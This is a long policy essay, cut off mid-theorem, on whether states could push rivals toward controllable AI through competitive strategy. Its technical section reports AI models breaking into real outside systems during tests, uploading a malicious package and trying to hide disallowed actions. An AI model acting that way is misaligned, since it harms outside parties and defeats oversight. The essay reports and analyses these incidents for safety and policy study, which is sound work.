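# Could states steer rivals' AI investment toward safer approaches through competitive strategy?

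## The question and what would have to be true

During the Cold War, American defence planners tried to steer Soviet military spending toward weapons that threatened the United States less, or into projects that wasted the money. This method, which the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall and later the scholar Thomas Mahnken did much to set out, is called competitive strategy. It is a long-term peacetime plan to change a particular rival's choices by using one's own lasting strengths against its weaknesses. The United States, China or another country might try the same with artificial intelligence, acting so that a rival chooses, for its own reasons, to build AI that is easier to control.

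Suppose, for example, that one government becomes very good at hijacking autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and lets its rival find out. The rival's defence ministry might decide that agents with broad access to its networks are a liability, and spend the money on narrower tools that need an officer's approval for every action. The ministry could make this choice without caring about AI safety in general. China could try this on the United States as readily as the United States could try it on China.

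The initiator is the state that tries to steer, and the rival is the state whose AI investment it tries to steer. An AI system is controllable to the extent that its operators can understand, correct, limit and stop it. This depends heavily on the approach, or paradigm, which is the basic way of building the system. Developers can build autonomous agents, question-answering systems that leave the acting to people, or collections of narrow tools. How much these differ in controllability is a technical question that can't be answered from their names alone.

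A cost-imposing strategy makes a course of action so expensive that a rival reconsiders it. A channeling strategy induces a rival to put its resources into activities that are wasteful or less threatening, which for AI means systems that are easier to control. Imposing costs can also help channel investment, since making autonomous agents more expensive can make narrower tools more attractive.

### How steering differs from slowing, threats and agreements

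Slowing a rival reduces its total AI progress, while steering changes how it divides its effort between approaches. Suppose a rival spends 100 units a year on AI, 80 on autonomous agents and 20 on more controllable systems. If the initiator halves that budget and the rival keeps its priorities, it will spend 40 and 10. It will do less of both the dangerous and the safe work, but agents will still get four-fifths of the money. Successful steering might leave the total at 100 and change the split to 50 and 50. Slowing gives more time, but steering changes which kind of system is likely to mature first. A badly chosen measure could slow a rival and also steer it toward agents. If its budget were cut to 60 units, the rival might put 58 of them into agents, because a competitor who is behind has little to spare for work that doesn't promise to help it catch up.

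In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development on safety grounds, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He wrote that the United States should slow China's progress, in part by keeping its restrictions on sales of the most advanced chips, and added that pacing the technology globally would require cooperation with China. Neither slowing China's progress nor cooperating on pace depends on China coming to prefer a different kind of AI.

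Deterrence by threat also differs from steering. A state that deters tells its rival what it will do if the rival crosses a line, and the rival holds back for as long as it believes the threat. Steering makes one of the rival's options a worse investment, without drawing a line or promising punishment. The two can overlap, because an ability to hijack agents is also an ability to attack, and the rival may take it as a threat whatever the initiator intended.

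Unlike negotiated limits, steering doesn't require the rival's consent or a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. That is most of its appeal when trust is low. The drawback is that the rival has promised nothing and can change course whenever its calculations change.

A more modest option is for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States has an interest in doing so even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. An AI-enabled cyber incident could spread through shared software and supply chains and harm both countries. Such cooperation might make AI less dangerous without changing any developer's approach. Steering rivals' investment is riskier, so it has to offer something that this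 narrower cooperation cannot.

### The rivalry in late 2026

American companies lead in the most advanced models, supported by an advantage in computing power. They have the newest chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China. Chinese companies have pursued wide adoption by offering cheaper models. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, while most American frontier models remain closed. ABC News reported that the Chinese models had gained ground even with American companies, despite the chip restrictions.

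Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, responded in September that the United States needs to develop more open-source models to counter China. His remark is a small piece of evidence that one country's choice of AI can alter what another country's officials want to build. But an American shift toward open weights would reduce control in one respect, because a developer can't recall or correct every copy of a model once strangers have copied its parameters. The remark also doesn't show that the United States has committed money to building such models.

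The US and Chinese governments have resumed talks on AI safety. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a new round at their Beijing summit in May (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the first session was held in September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Lim and Kok reported a proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

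The Washington summit turned that proposal into an agreement in principle. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to establish a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both the Chinese and White House versions. The two match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major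 breakthrough from the summit as a whole. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, wrote as the summit closed that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement.

Progress since then has been slow. In IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026), Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on 10 November that the exchanges were technical and still in progress, with nothing to announce. Bessent was more positive in a speech reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He said that the United States had begun work on the new round and that the two countries were building direct channels for prompt warnings. A week later the November session had still not taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*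 (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. According to the Chinese readout in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain always under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation. On the same day, Trump promised the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026).

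None of the agreed measures addresses which approach to AI a state takes. The channel is for incidents, and the dialogue is for exchanging views. A government cannot yet use these talks to get its rival to build a different kind of AI, though a working channel might make other attempts less dangerous.

### Five conditions

Steering could succeed only if five conditions were all true, which is a demanding requirement. For example, five independent conditions that each had a 70 per cent chance of being true would all be true about one time in six. The conditions are inferred from the points at which such a plan could fail.

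A little arithmetic connects them. Let *g* be the advantage, in the rival's own eyes, of the more dangerous approach over the more controllable one, counting whatever the rival values, such as military use, profit and speed. Let *d* be the extra cost that the initiator's action puts on the dangerous approach, and *s* the extra cost it puts on the safer one. A rival that simply compares the two will switch only if

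*d* − *s* > *g*.

If *g* is 10, a measure that adds 12 to the cost of the dangerous approach and 1 to the cost of the safer one succeeds. Adding 12 to both makes the rival poorer without changing its choice.

First, a more controllable approach must exist and be useful enough to attract the rival, so *g* must not be too large. Its size depends heavily on the safety-performance trade-off, the extent to which safety work reduces a developer's capability or speed. Zhang and Du consider AI's growing capacity to act its most important recent change. Agents can plan, write and run code, use tools and obtain credentials, which makes them both valuable and hard to contain. If developers can gain control only by removing those abilities, *g* will be large, perhaps too large for any initiator to overcome. If control mostly makes a system more dependable, *g* may be small. It may even be negative, in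 which case a rival would need at most better information to choose the safer approach. Competitive pressure can change the rival's choice only between those extremes.

The initiator must also be able to predict the rival's response, which requires knowing roughly how the rival values each approach and whose valuation counts. Private companies make many of the decisions in both countries, so a measure that alarms a defence ministry may not influence the largest developers. American analysts can download and examine China's open models, while Chinese analysts can see much less of closed American models. Talks can supply some of the missing information. The former US officials in Chow's report valued AI safety dialogue partly for the insight it gives into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials presumably value it for similar insight into the United States. However, even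 good information about a rival's present position doesn't establish how it will react to an attempt to steer it.

Pressure must fall more heavily on dangerous approaches than on safe ones, so that *d* exceeds *s* by a wide enough margin. This is difficult with shared inputs, which are resources that both safer and more dangerous approaches need. For example, a developer who cannot get advanced chips has less computing power both for agents and for research on controlling them. Restricting chips may be a sound way to slow a rival, but on its face it does not steer the rival toward safer approaches. An initiator would do better with a measure tied to some feature of the dangerous approach, such as the exposure of autonomous agents to hijacking. It could also publish good methods of control, which would lower the cost of the safer approach and make *s* negative.

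The inequality covers only two of a rival's options. A real rival could also speed up, hide its work, drop safeguards to save time, retaliate in some other field, or attack. So its response must not create greater dangers than the ones it removes. The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own security make another feel less secure and respond in kind. Relations between the United States and China in 2026 give little reason to expect either to interpret the other's actions charitably. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China has accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. When Amodei's essay appeared, China's foreign ministry warned about fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run *Global Times* called his remarks a "Cold War playbook" for AI,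 ABC News reported. Amodei is a company executive who openly wanted to slow China down. Chinese officials would be unlikely to respond more warmly if they discovered a government plan to redirect Chinese investment.

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and he called for people to keep control of AI, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). A Chinese government could sincerely want controllable AI and still reject it if the United States seemed to be pushing it, because officials suspected that safer meant slower. According to Zhang and Du, American officials worry that slowing down would let China catch up, while Chinese officials worry that it would leave China further behind.

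Finally, the initiator must be able to bear the effects on its own AI. To make a rival fear for its agents, the initiator may have to build formidable offensive agents, which could escape its control. The weaknesses it demonstrates in the rival's systems probably exist in its own. Control methods it shares may make the rival's AI more reliable, and so more useful in war. The plan would fail if it raised the danger from the initiator's systems more than it lowered the danger from the rival's, even if the rival did exactly what the planners wanted.

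Domestic politics limits the sacrifices an initiating state can make. To make controllable AI attractive by example, its own developers would have to adopt it first and accept any loss in performance. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins", and he has argued against stronger regulation, saying it could let China overtake the United States. An administration that holds this view has little reason to accept setbacks for its own developers, though it might gladly impose them on China's.

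## Strategic theory: how one state tries to shape another's spending

The idea of steering a rival's spending grew out of a pessimistic view of the Cold War. Marshall (1972), in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, argued that the United States was in an extended arms competition with the Soviet Union and would remain in it whatever came of the arms control talks then under way. The report stayed classified until 2010. Marshall thought the competition was practically unavoidable, but that the United States could influence what form it took, partly through arms control and more through its own conduct.

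The more serious classified studies found that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other's arms programmes more slowly, and in much more complicated ways, than advocates of arms control often suggested. The advocates often argued that each American programme provoked a Soviet response and that American restraint might bring Soviet restraint. Marshall considered the usual versions of this idea either plainly false or very doubtful.

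Both governments had budgets that were more or less fixed over short periods, so money for one programme had to come out of another. In each, many organisations with conflicting goals helped choose the country's forces, which slowed and diluted any response to an opponent's move or a new technology. Both governments also had habits. The Soviet Union's separate and prestigious air defence service, for example, had every reason to ask for more money when American bombers improved.

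Marshall thought the United States could probably force the Soviet Union, to some extent, to spend more in chosen areas, leaving less money for areas that threatened the United States more. He argued that American planners should ask where the United States was ahead, what problems the Soviets had, and how to move the competition into areas that favored the United States. They should also decide where to let the Soviets lead, since trying to lead in every important technology had become too expensive.

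Marshall saw little value in unilateral restraint. If one side builds weapons that can destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, the other may have to pay for expensive protection, or scrap the threatened missiles and lose what it spent on them. He thought a good competitor would not forgo such weapons in the hope that its opponent would do the same. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a state should not give up autonomous agents and wait for its rival to follow, because the rival will do so only if its own calculations change.

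The likely American goals Marshall identified included arranging strategic forces to make accidental war and rapid escalation less probable, and making it harder for the Soviets to stay competitive. He accepted that such goals would conflict. They conflict in AI too, because heavy pressure may make a rival both weaker and more careless. A government that wants its rival to be both weak and careful will sometimes have to choose.

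### Mahnken's framework

Thomas Mahnken developed these ideas into a framework that is not specific to the Soviet Union. *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (Mahnken 2014) placed cost imposition within a broader family of competitive strategies. *Small States Have Options Too* (Mahnken 2016) followed Bradford Lee in dividing that family into four types, and *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken 2017) set out how to plan and judge such a strategy.

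A state that pursues denial tries to convince a rival's leaders that they cannot reach their goals by military means. Cost imposition leaves those goals within reach but makes them so costly that accommodation looks better. Mahnken counts channeling as a form of cost imposition. A Cold War planner could be content whether a rival wasted its money or turned to something less threatening. Waste doesn't help AI safety, because a rival that wastes its money on badly controlled agents still has those agents.

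A state can also attack a rival's strategy by inducing the rival to defeat itself. In the 1970s and 1980s the US Army and Air Force developed the AirLand Battle doctrine, which exploited Soviet commanders' need to plan operations in detail beforehand and was meant to shake their confidence in the whole plan. Mahnken regards China's weapons for keeping American forces at a distance as the same kind of move against the United States. The last kind of strategy attacks a rival's political system by exploiting its factions. Mahnken's example is the debate among Soviet leaders that followed Ronald Reagan's announcement of a missile defence plan in 1983.

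A state trying to steer a rival toward controllable AI would rely mainly on denial and cost imposition. It might also help a faction in the rival state, such as a security agency that already distrusts autonomous agents and would welcome evidence against them. Mahnken's 2016 article describes competitive strategies as generally having limited aims, meant to change a rival's calculations rather than overthrow its government. Helping a faction is a way of attacking the rival's political system, which fits poorly with those aims. It is also risky, because officials who thought a foreign power was cultivating their colleagues would probably reject whatever those colleagues proposed.

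Mahnken lists five considerations for planners. Planners should target a particular adversary whose goals, strengths, weaknesses and inclinations they understand. They need enough information to tell whether the strategy is working, or at least to catch harmful side effects. They should make use of both sides' limited resources, and remember that both are bureaucracies whose preferences and culture can lead them to choices far from the best one. They should also use time, by choosing when to act and by delaying the rival's most dangerous projects. Finally, they should expect surprising responses, because the rival will also be trying to turn the competition in its favor.

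Time is likely to be the biggest obstacle to using this kind of strategy in AI. The effects of a peacetime strategy often take years to appear, according to the 2016 article, but developers now replace their leading models within months. A government could still be collecting evidence of how a rival responded to one generation of agents when the rival moves on to the next.

For planning, Mahnken reduces the competition to three moves: an action, the rival's response, and a counter-action. The initiator needs at least a rough idea of the response before it acts, and its counter-action should make use of what it learns from the real response. Suppose a government shows in a public exercise that it can hijack a common type of AI agent. If its rival responds by restricting what its own agents can do, the government could reward that choice by publishing good tools for supervising limited systems.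 But the rival might instead harden its agents and buy more of them. A planner who wanted only advantage would then look for another weakness, while one who wanted safer AI might have to stop, because each further round would give the rival more reason to invest in agents that nobody can interrupt.

Mahnken considers a strategy successful if the initiator imposes costs on its rival out of proportion to its own spending, gains more options while the rival loses dangerous ones, and sets the pace so that the rival has to react. By these measures, he judged that the United States had recently performed poorly and was often the target of other states' cost-imposing strategies. The measures don't cover safety. A state could do well on all of them while its rival's AI became harder to control, so it would need a further test, such as the share of the rival's effort that goes to controllable systems.

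Ekman (2015), in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, is more cautious about how often the method applies. Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, describes a spectrum of military competition that runs from leaving a rival's strength uncontested, which saves money, to drawing the rival into a response that hurts the rival more than the initiator. He considers the second outcome the best case but an infrequent one. To achieve it, the initiator must predict the response correctly. The rival may build a weapon that only counters the initiator's, which tends to be cheaper than building the same kind. A successful counter may also make the initiator's earlier purchases obsolete, leaving the initiator with the heavier cost.

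### The Pentagon's attempt to make it routine

The US government once tried to make competitive strategy a routine part of its administration. In February 1986, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that it would be a major theme of his department, and the Competitive Strategies Initiative followed. Temporary task forces wrote proposals, a council of senior officials approved them, and a colonel and three other officers ran the office day to day. Andre (1990) reviewed the effort in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, under a contract with the Pentagon. He drew on internal papers and on people who had taken part, and he sympathised with those people.

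The planners looked five to twenty or more years ahead and treated three moves as the minimum for analysis. One of their aims was to influence the opponent "to divert resources to less threatening forces or doctrine", which is close to what steering would mean for AI. Another was to encourage the opponent to keep forces that the United States could easily defeat, which in AI would work against safety. A rival's poorly controlled agents might be the easiest to hijack, and a general who knew how to hijack them could reasonably prefer that the rival keep them.

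The initiative's guidelines also advised working with an opponent's lasting predispositions, because people respond most predictably in ways that suit their own values and interests. An American attempt to influence China that followed this advice would start with reasons Chinese officials already have for wanting control over AI. Likewise, a Chinese attempt to influence the United States might appeal to American companies' fear of liability or to the armed forces' dislike of equipment that ignores orders.

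The first task force, which studied a large conventional war centred on Europe, began work in July 1987 and reported within three months. Its members started with more than 100 assessed vulnerabilities in a Soviet-led offensive, identified 38 possible points of leverage, of which 19 were of direct military interest to the Pentagon, and turned these into four proposals. Senior intelligence officials reviewed the work and found most of it sound, but they objected to a proposal for large offensive campaigns outside the main theatre. That proposal relied on nine Soviet vulnerabilities, of which the officials judged one valid, five conditional and three invalid. American analysts had by then studied the Soviet armed forces for four decades, much longer than any government has studied a rival's AI developers.

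The proposals were hard to test. A war game committee concluded after six months that they would strengthen deterrence, but Congress's General Accounting Office found that the simulations had not clearly shown this. The Pentagon's programme analysts planned a longer study that would have examined Soviet countermeasures in its second phase, but they abandoned it before reaching that phase. The Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed services, did consider Soviet reactions in a separate review. It saw some merit in the proposals but had serious doubts about whether the country could afford them or produce the weapons.

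Soviet officials and commentators noticed the initiative almost at once. Andre counted scores of articles between autumn 1987 and winter 1988, in *Pravda*, *Kommunist*, the military press and similar outlets, many of them by Georgiy Arbatov, the director of a Moscow institute that studied the United States. He concluded that the Soviets took the programme very seriously, understood this kind of planning well, and foresaw bad consequences for themselves that its American managers had played down or missed. The articles are reasonable evidence that the Soviets were alarmed, but weak evidence that the initiative changed their spending, since publishing an article takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone in Moscow moved money from one weapon to another. Public alarm could also have served a diplomatic purpose. The initiative's staff expected the Soviets to use arms control talks to delay,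 limit or eliminate the Western weapons that worried them.

The initiative was all but dead by the time Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, left office in January 1989. Andre blames budget politics above all. Weinberger and Carlucci both wanted the strategies to influence spending decisions, and the first task force had favoured missiles, unmanned aircraft and mines. It had said little about the manned aircraft and other major systems that the services most wanted. Some officials suspected the services and the Joint Staff of demanding one study after another to avoid changing any budgets. There was also a quarrel over whether the war gamers could examine secret weapons programmes. In November 1988 the deputy secretary, William Taft, issued a memorandum ruling that out for the rest of the administration, which Andre says effectively derailed the whole effort.

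Andre agrees with the service chiefs' criticism that none of the war games had dealt with trade-offs, so nobody knew what the new weapons would be worth once the Pentagon had cut something else to pay for them. The next defence secretary, Richard Cheney, at first showed little interest, and in late 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall. By 1990 the office had shrunk to one officer, five levels below the secretary. It closed in 1991, according to Ekman, who nevertheless recommended reviving its methods against China.

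A plan to steer AI would face similar resistance at home, because someone would have to stop funding whatever the plan judged dangerous. The Pentagon couldn't sustain four years of active work on a strategy meant to look twenty years ahead. Yet formal planning may not have been essential. Marshall said in 1988 that earlier officials who had tried to influence Soviet spending had done "little staff work" and "little detailed analysis", since the benefits seemed almost self-evident to them. Their confidence alone doesn't show whether good judgment can replace much of the analysis or whether they were confident without much reason.

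### A rival's budget, worked as an illustration

In *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, Shishko (1979) distinguished two approaches that researchers were taking to long-term competition. One was based on business planning and was close to Marshall's, and the other was based on microeconomics and game theory. Shishko suggested that future research might combine them. The economic approach is useful for asking how much of one kind of AI a rival will buy if the other kind becomes more expensive.

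The following numbers are an illustration and do not estimate any country's behaviour. Let *x* be a rival's effort on a dangerous approach, such as highly autonomous agents, and *y* its effort on a safer one. The rival has a budget of 100 and wants to make

2√*x* + √*y*

as large as possible. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so that each additional unit of effort is worth less than the last. The 2 means that the rival values the dangerous approach twice as much as the safer one for the same amount of effort.

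The rival does best when the last unit of money buys equal value in both places. If a unit of *x* costs *p* and a unit of *y* costs *q*, this happens when

*x*/*y* = 4(*q*/*p*)².

At equal prices the rival therefore puts four times as much effort into the dangerous approach.

| Situation | Budget | Effort on dangerous approach | Effort on safer approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost 1 per unit | 100 | 80 | 20 |
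| Only the dangerous approach doubles in cost | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| Both double in cost | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the dangerous approach doubles, and the rival is alarmed | 240 | 80 | 80 |

Doubling the cost of only the dangerous approach steers the rival successfully. The rival's effort on that approach falls by more than half, and its effort on the safer one rises. An observer who tracked only spending could easily miss this, because the rival still spends two-thirds of its budget on the dangerous approach but gets less for it.

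A restriction on advanced chips would roughly double both costs, which has the same effect as halving the rival's budget. Dangerous effort falls to 40, nearly as low as under the targeted measure, but safer effort falls to 10.

An alarmed rival may raise its budget, which can undo the benefit. When only the dangerous approach becomes more expensive, the rival would need a budget of about 167 to get back the total value it had at the start, and it would then put 56 units into each approach. If it raises its budget to 240, dangerous effort returns to 80. The initiator has then gained nothing if the danger comes from the amount of dangerous work. Safer effort has by then quadrupled, which might help if what matters is which approach matures first, though the rival is now putting far more effort into AI altogether.

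Under the formula, the rival is fairly willing to substitute one approach for the other. A rival that saw them as poor substitutes would shift less of its effort when prices changed. One that saw them as near-perfect substitutes might ignore a small price change, then switch completely after a slightly larger one. An initiator would have to know which sort of rival it faced, and it is unlikely to learn this from budget documents.

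### Five levers for AI

A state could use five levers to try to change what its rival pays for each approach to AI, how useful each approach is, or what the rival believes about them. The older theory is about weapons, and applying it to AI is an inference. The figures below come from changing one number at a time in the same illustration.

The most direct method is to raise the cost of the dangerous approach, for instance by showing an ability to hijack agents. The rival would then have to isolate and monitor its agents and check their actions, and the initiator hopes that it would switch to narrower tools, which need less protection. Mahnken's 2016 article describes how cyber attacks on American government networks led officials to add layers of security, at considerable expense and with some loss of efficiency, but not to give up the networks. A rival may likewise secure its agents and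 keep using them. The strategy could still do some good in that case, since permission limits and good records of what an agent has done help its operators as well as keeping intruders out. But if a cheap software repair defeats an expensive attack, the initiator will have spent more than its rival and shown it how to protect its agents. The rival may also respond to the threat of sabotage rather than to the added cost.

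Better defences instead make the dangerous approach less useful. Suppose a rival wants agents mainly to break into foreign networks. If the owners of those networks fix their flaws and isolate their most important systems, the agents will achieve less and become a poorer investment. When the rival's valuation of the dangerous approach falls from 2 to 1, the rival splits its effort 50-50. This is denial in Mahnken's sense, and the defences are worth having even if the rival never changes its plans. Small states could contribute too, since they can protect their own networks without a leading AI industry.

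However, defence affects only the uses it can block. Agents that write software or run laboratories remain just as valuable when foreign networks are secure. If intrusion is a small part of what the rival wants, perfect defences might reduce its valuation only from 2 to 1.8, and it would still put 76 units into the dangerous approach. The rival could also respond to stronger defences by building stronger and more independent agents. And a defender that relies on autonomous agents because human staff react too slowly gives its rival another reason to build them.

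A third option is to demonstrate success with a safer approach. Governments and companies copy what works, and a convincing demonstration could correct a rival's belief that control means poor performance. If the rival comes to value the safer approach as highly as the dangerous one, it again splits its effort 50-50 between them. The demonstration would have to involve something the rival cares about and can check. A narrow system that helped an army repair its vehicles faster, with officers approving each decision, would be more persuasive than a speech about responsible AI.

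Mahnken writes that a government can reveal a military capability to influence a rival or conceal it to keep it effective in a war. The same choice applies to a good method of controlling AI if the method also gives the initiator a military advantage. A display can also persuade the rival that AI as a whole deserves a larger budget, as in the illustration. Or the rival may copy the performance but leave out the officers.

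A sceptical audience might not believe the display. In September 2026, American politicians and AI executives disagreed publicly about whether to slow AI development. Qi (2026) reported in the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts thought both sides had the same aim of containing China and preserving American technological dominance. The article is a state newspaper's selection of opinions, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials or engineers think in private. But if experts can take both a call to slow down and a refusal to do so as evidence of one plan, they could easily take an American display of careful AI the same way.

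A state can lower the cost of the safer approach by giving away safety technology, such as ways to test a system before use, record its decisions or stop it reliably. Halving that cost moves the illustrative rival to about 67 and 67. Doubling the cost of the dangerous approach also produces an equal split, but halving the cost of the safer one gives the rival twice as much of both and leaves it about a tenth better off than when it started. A rival that benefits has less reason to be alarmed. Ekman accepts that a state may want a competitor to be stronger in some areas, such as command and control of nuclear weapons.

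The gift could nevertheless help the wrong approach by making autonomous agents more dependable. If it raises the rival's valuation of the dangerous approach from 2 to 3 and does nothing for the safer one, the rival moves to spending 90 on the dangerous approach and 10 on the safer one. The agents might be better controlled than before, but there would be many more of them. The rival may also suspect that the gift contains a hidden defect or a backdoor. Publishing the method openly would help reduce that suspicion, because the rival's engineers could inspect it themselves, but the initiator would then be giving it to everyone else as well.

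Pressure and gifts work better together than either does alone. If the initiator doubles the cost of the dangerous approach and halves the cost of the safer one, the rival chooses 25 and 100. It loses about a tenth of the value it started with, compared with nearly a quarter under pressure alone, so it has less to recover by raising its budget. Combining the two is politically difficult because the same government would have to attack its rival's agents, help its rival's safety engineers, and persuade the rival that the help was sincere.

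The last way to shape a rival's spending is to mislead it about what works. A state might publish false results suggesting that autonomous agents always fail at a certain scale, or pretend to abandon an agent programme while continuing it in secret. A rival that believed this would think the dangerous approach less promising and spend its money elsewhere. The deceiving state would need no new capability, and the rival would feel no pressure if the deception held.

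Deception is probably the worst of the five for safety. A rival with enough computing power can test a false claim, and a single successful experiment would expose the lie. Its officials would then have good reason to distrust every honest warning, published method and display of safer AI from the same source. Deception could also be dangerous if the rival believed it. If a state exaggerated how well a control method worked to make the safer approach attractive, the rival might rely on that method and deploy systems it could not stop. The initiator's own researchers and allies might also believe the false results unless it told them the truth, and anyone it told could leak it.

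### Threatening trade to get a deal

A state can also use pressure to push a rival into an agreement, which the rival can sign to end the pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) proposed in October that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a deal binding both countries on the pace of AI development. They were writing soon after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace, and after several incidents in which unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyber attacks. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

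Goldstein and Salib seek a bargain about pace that leaves China's choice of approach alone, so their plan would fail for different reasons than steering would. A throttling threat fails if Chinese leaders doubt that the United States would carry it out or expect the throttling to continue after they sign. Steering fails if the initiator wrongly predicts how the rival will spend its money. If the United States carried out the threat with restrictions that made AI in general more expensive, it would slow China down without steering it toward a different approach.

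Chinese and American negotiators can already discuss trade and AI at the same meeting. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists the channel for AI incidents among the results of the September summit, along with further work on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and a Chinese commitment to buy American coal. This doesn't show that either government would exchange trade concessions for limits on AI.

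A restriction is difficult to use for bargaining and steering at the same time. To steer Chinese developers, it has to last long enough for them to plan around it. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to reorganise years of research around a restriction that Washington may trade away at the next summit, yet the restriction works as a bargaining threat only if the United States will lift it once China agrees. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as caught between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement on chips and computing power, and called a middle path more likely than either.

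## Technical evidence on AI that is easier to control

A state can steer a rival toward a safer approach only if someone knows how to build it. Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of AI that might be easier to control, but none yet matches the abilities of a general autonomous agent while being much easier to control. Narrow tools work well but can't do everything that agents do. Scientist AI, the most ambitious alternative, would make predictions without pursuing goals, but it is still in development. Developers already use models that write out their reasoning in readable language, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the models do.

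### What the alternatives have to compete with

A rival has good reasons to want agents, though they can't yet replace its researchers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses a model the company described in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development while people remained involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. While people still have to take part, asking them to approve important steps adds relatively little delay. Approval will slow the work more if agents learn to do the whole job, because the person giving it will then be the slowest part of the process.

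Agents have also done serious things that their developers did not want. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, acknowledged that Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.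 It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Such incidents make agents more expensive for their owners without any action by a foreign government. A state that wanted to discourage its rival from building agents could cite these incidents instead of staging an attack. But even Anthropic, which investigated them, did not give up on capable models and went on to build a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. A rival government would probably need worse experiences, or a better alternative, to give up on such models.

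### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system was meant to help researchers and to act as a guardrail on any agents that other developers built despite the risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then made a mathematical case that such a system would be safe.

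They trace the danger in today's models to how developers train them. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who judge them, which favours answers that influence people over answers that are simply honest. A model can end up pursuing goals that nobody specified and that may not show in what it writes.

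Scientist AI would begin with relabelled training data. If an author writes that a drug works, the system records only that the author wrote it, and leaves open whether the drug works. It then has to explain why the author wrote it. The drug may work, or the author may own shares in the manufacturer. This is supposed to let the system learn from human writing without adopting the writers' beliefs or aims.

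The core of the system, the predictor, learns to estimate how likely each open statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from some starting assumptions and all the evidence. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

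Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The predictor can correctly forecast that publishing a warning about a bank would cause a run on it, but training favours neither versions of the predictor that cause bank runs nor versions that prevent them. Developers are also not allowed to choose between two versions by comparing how well each did after release.

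The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond an acceptable level even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

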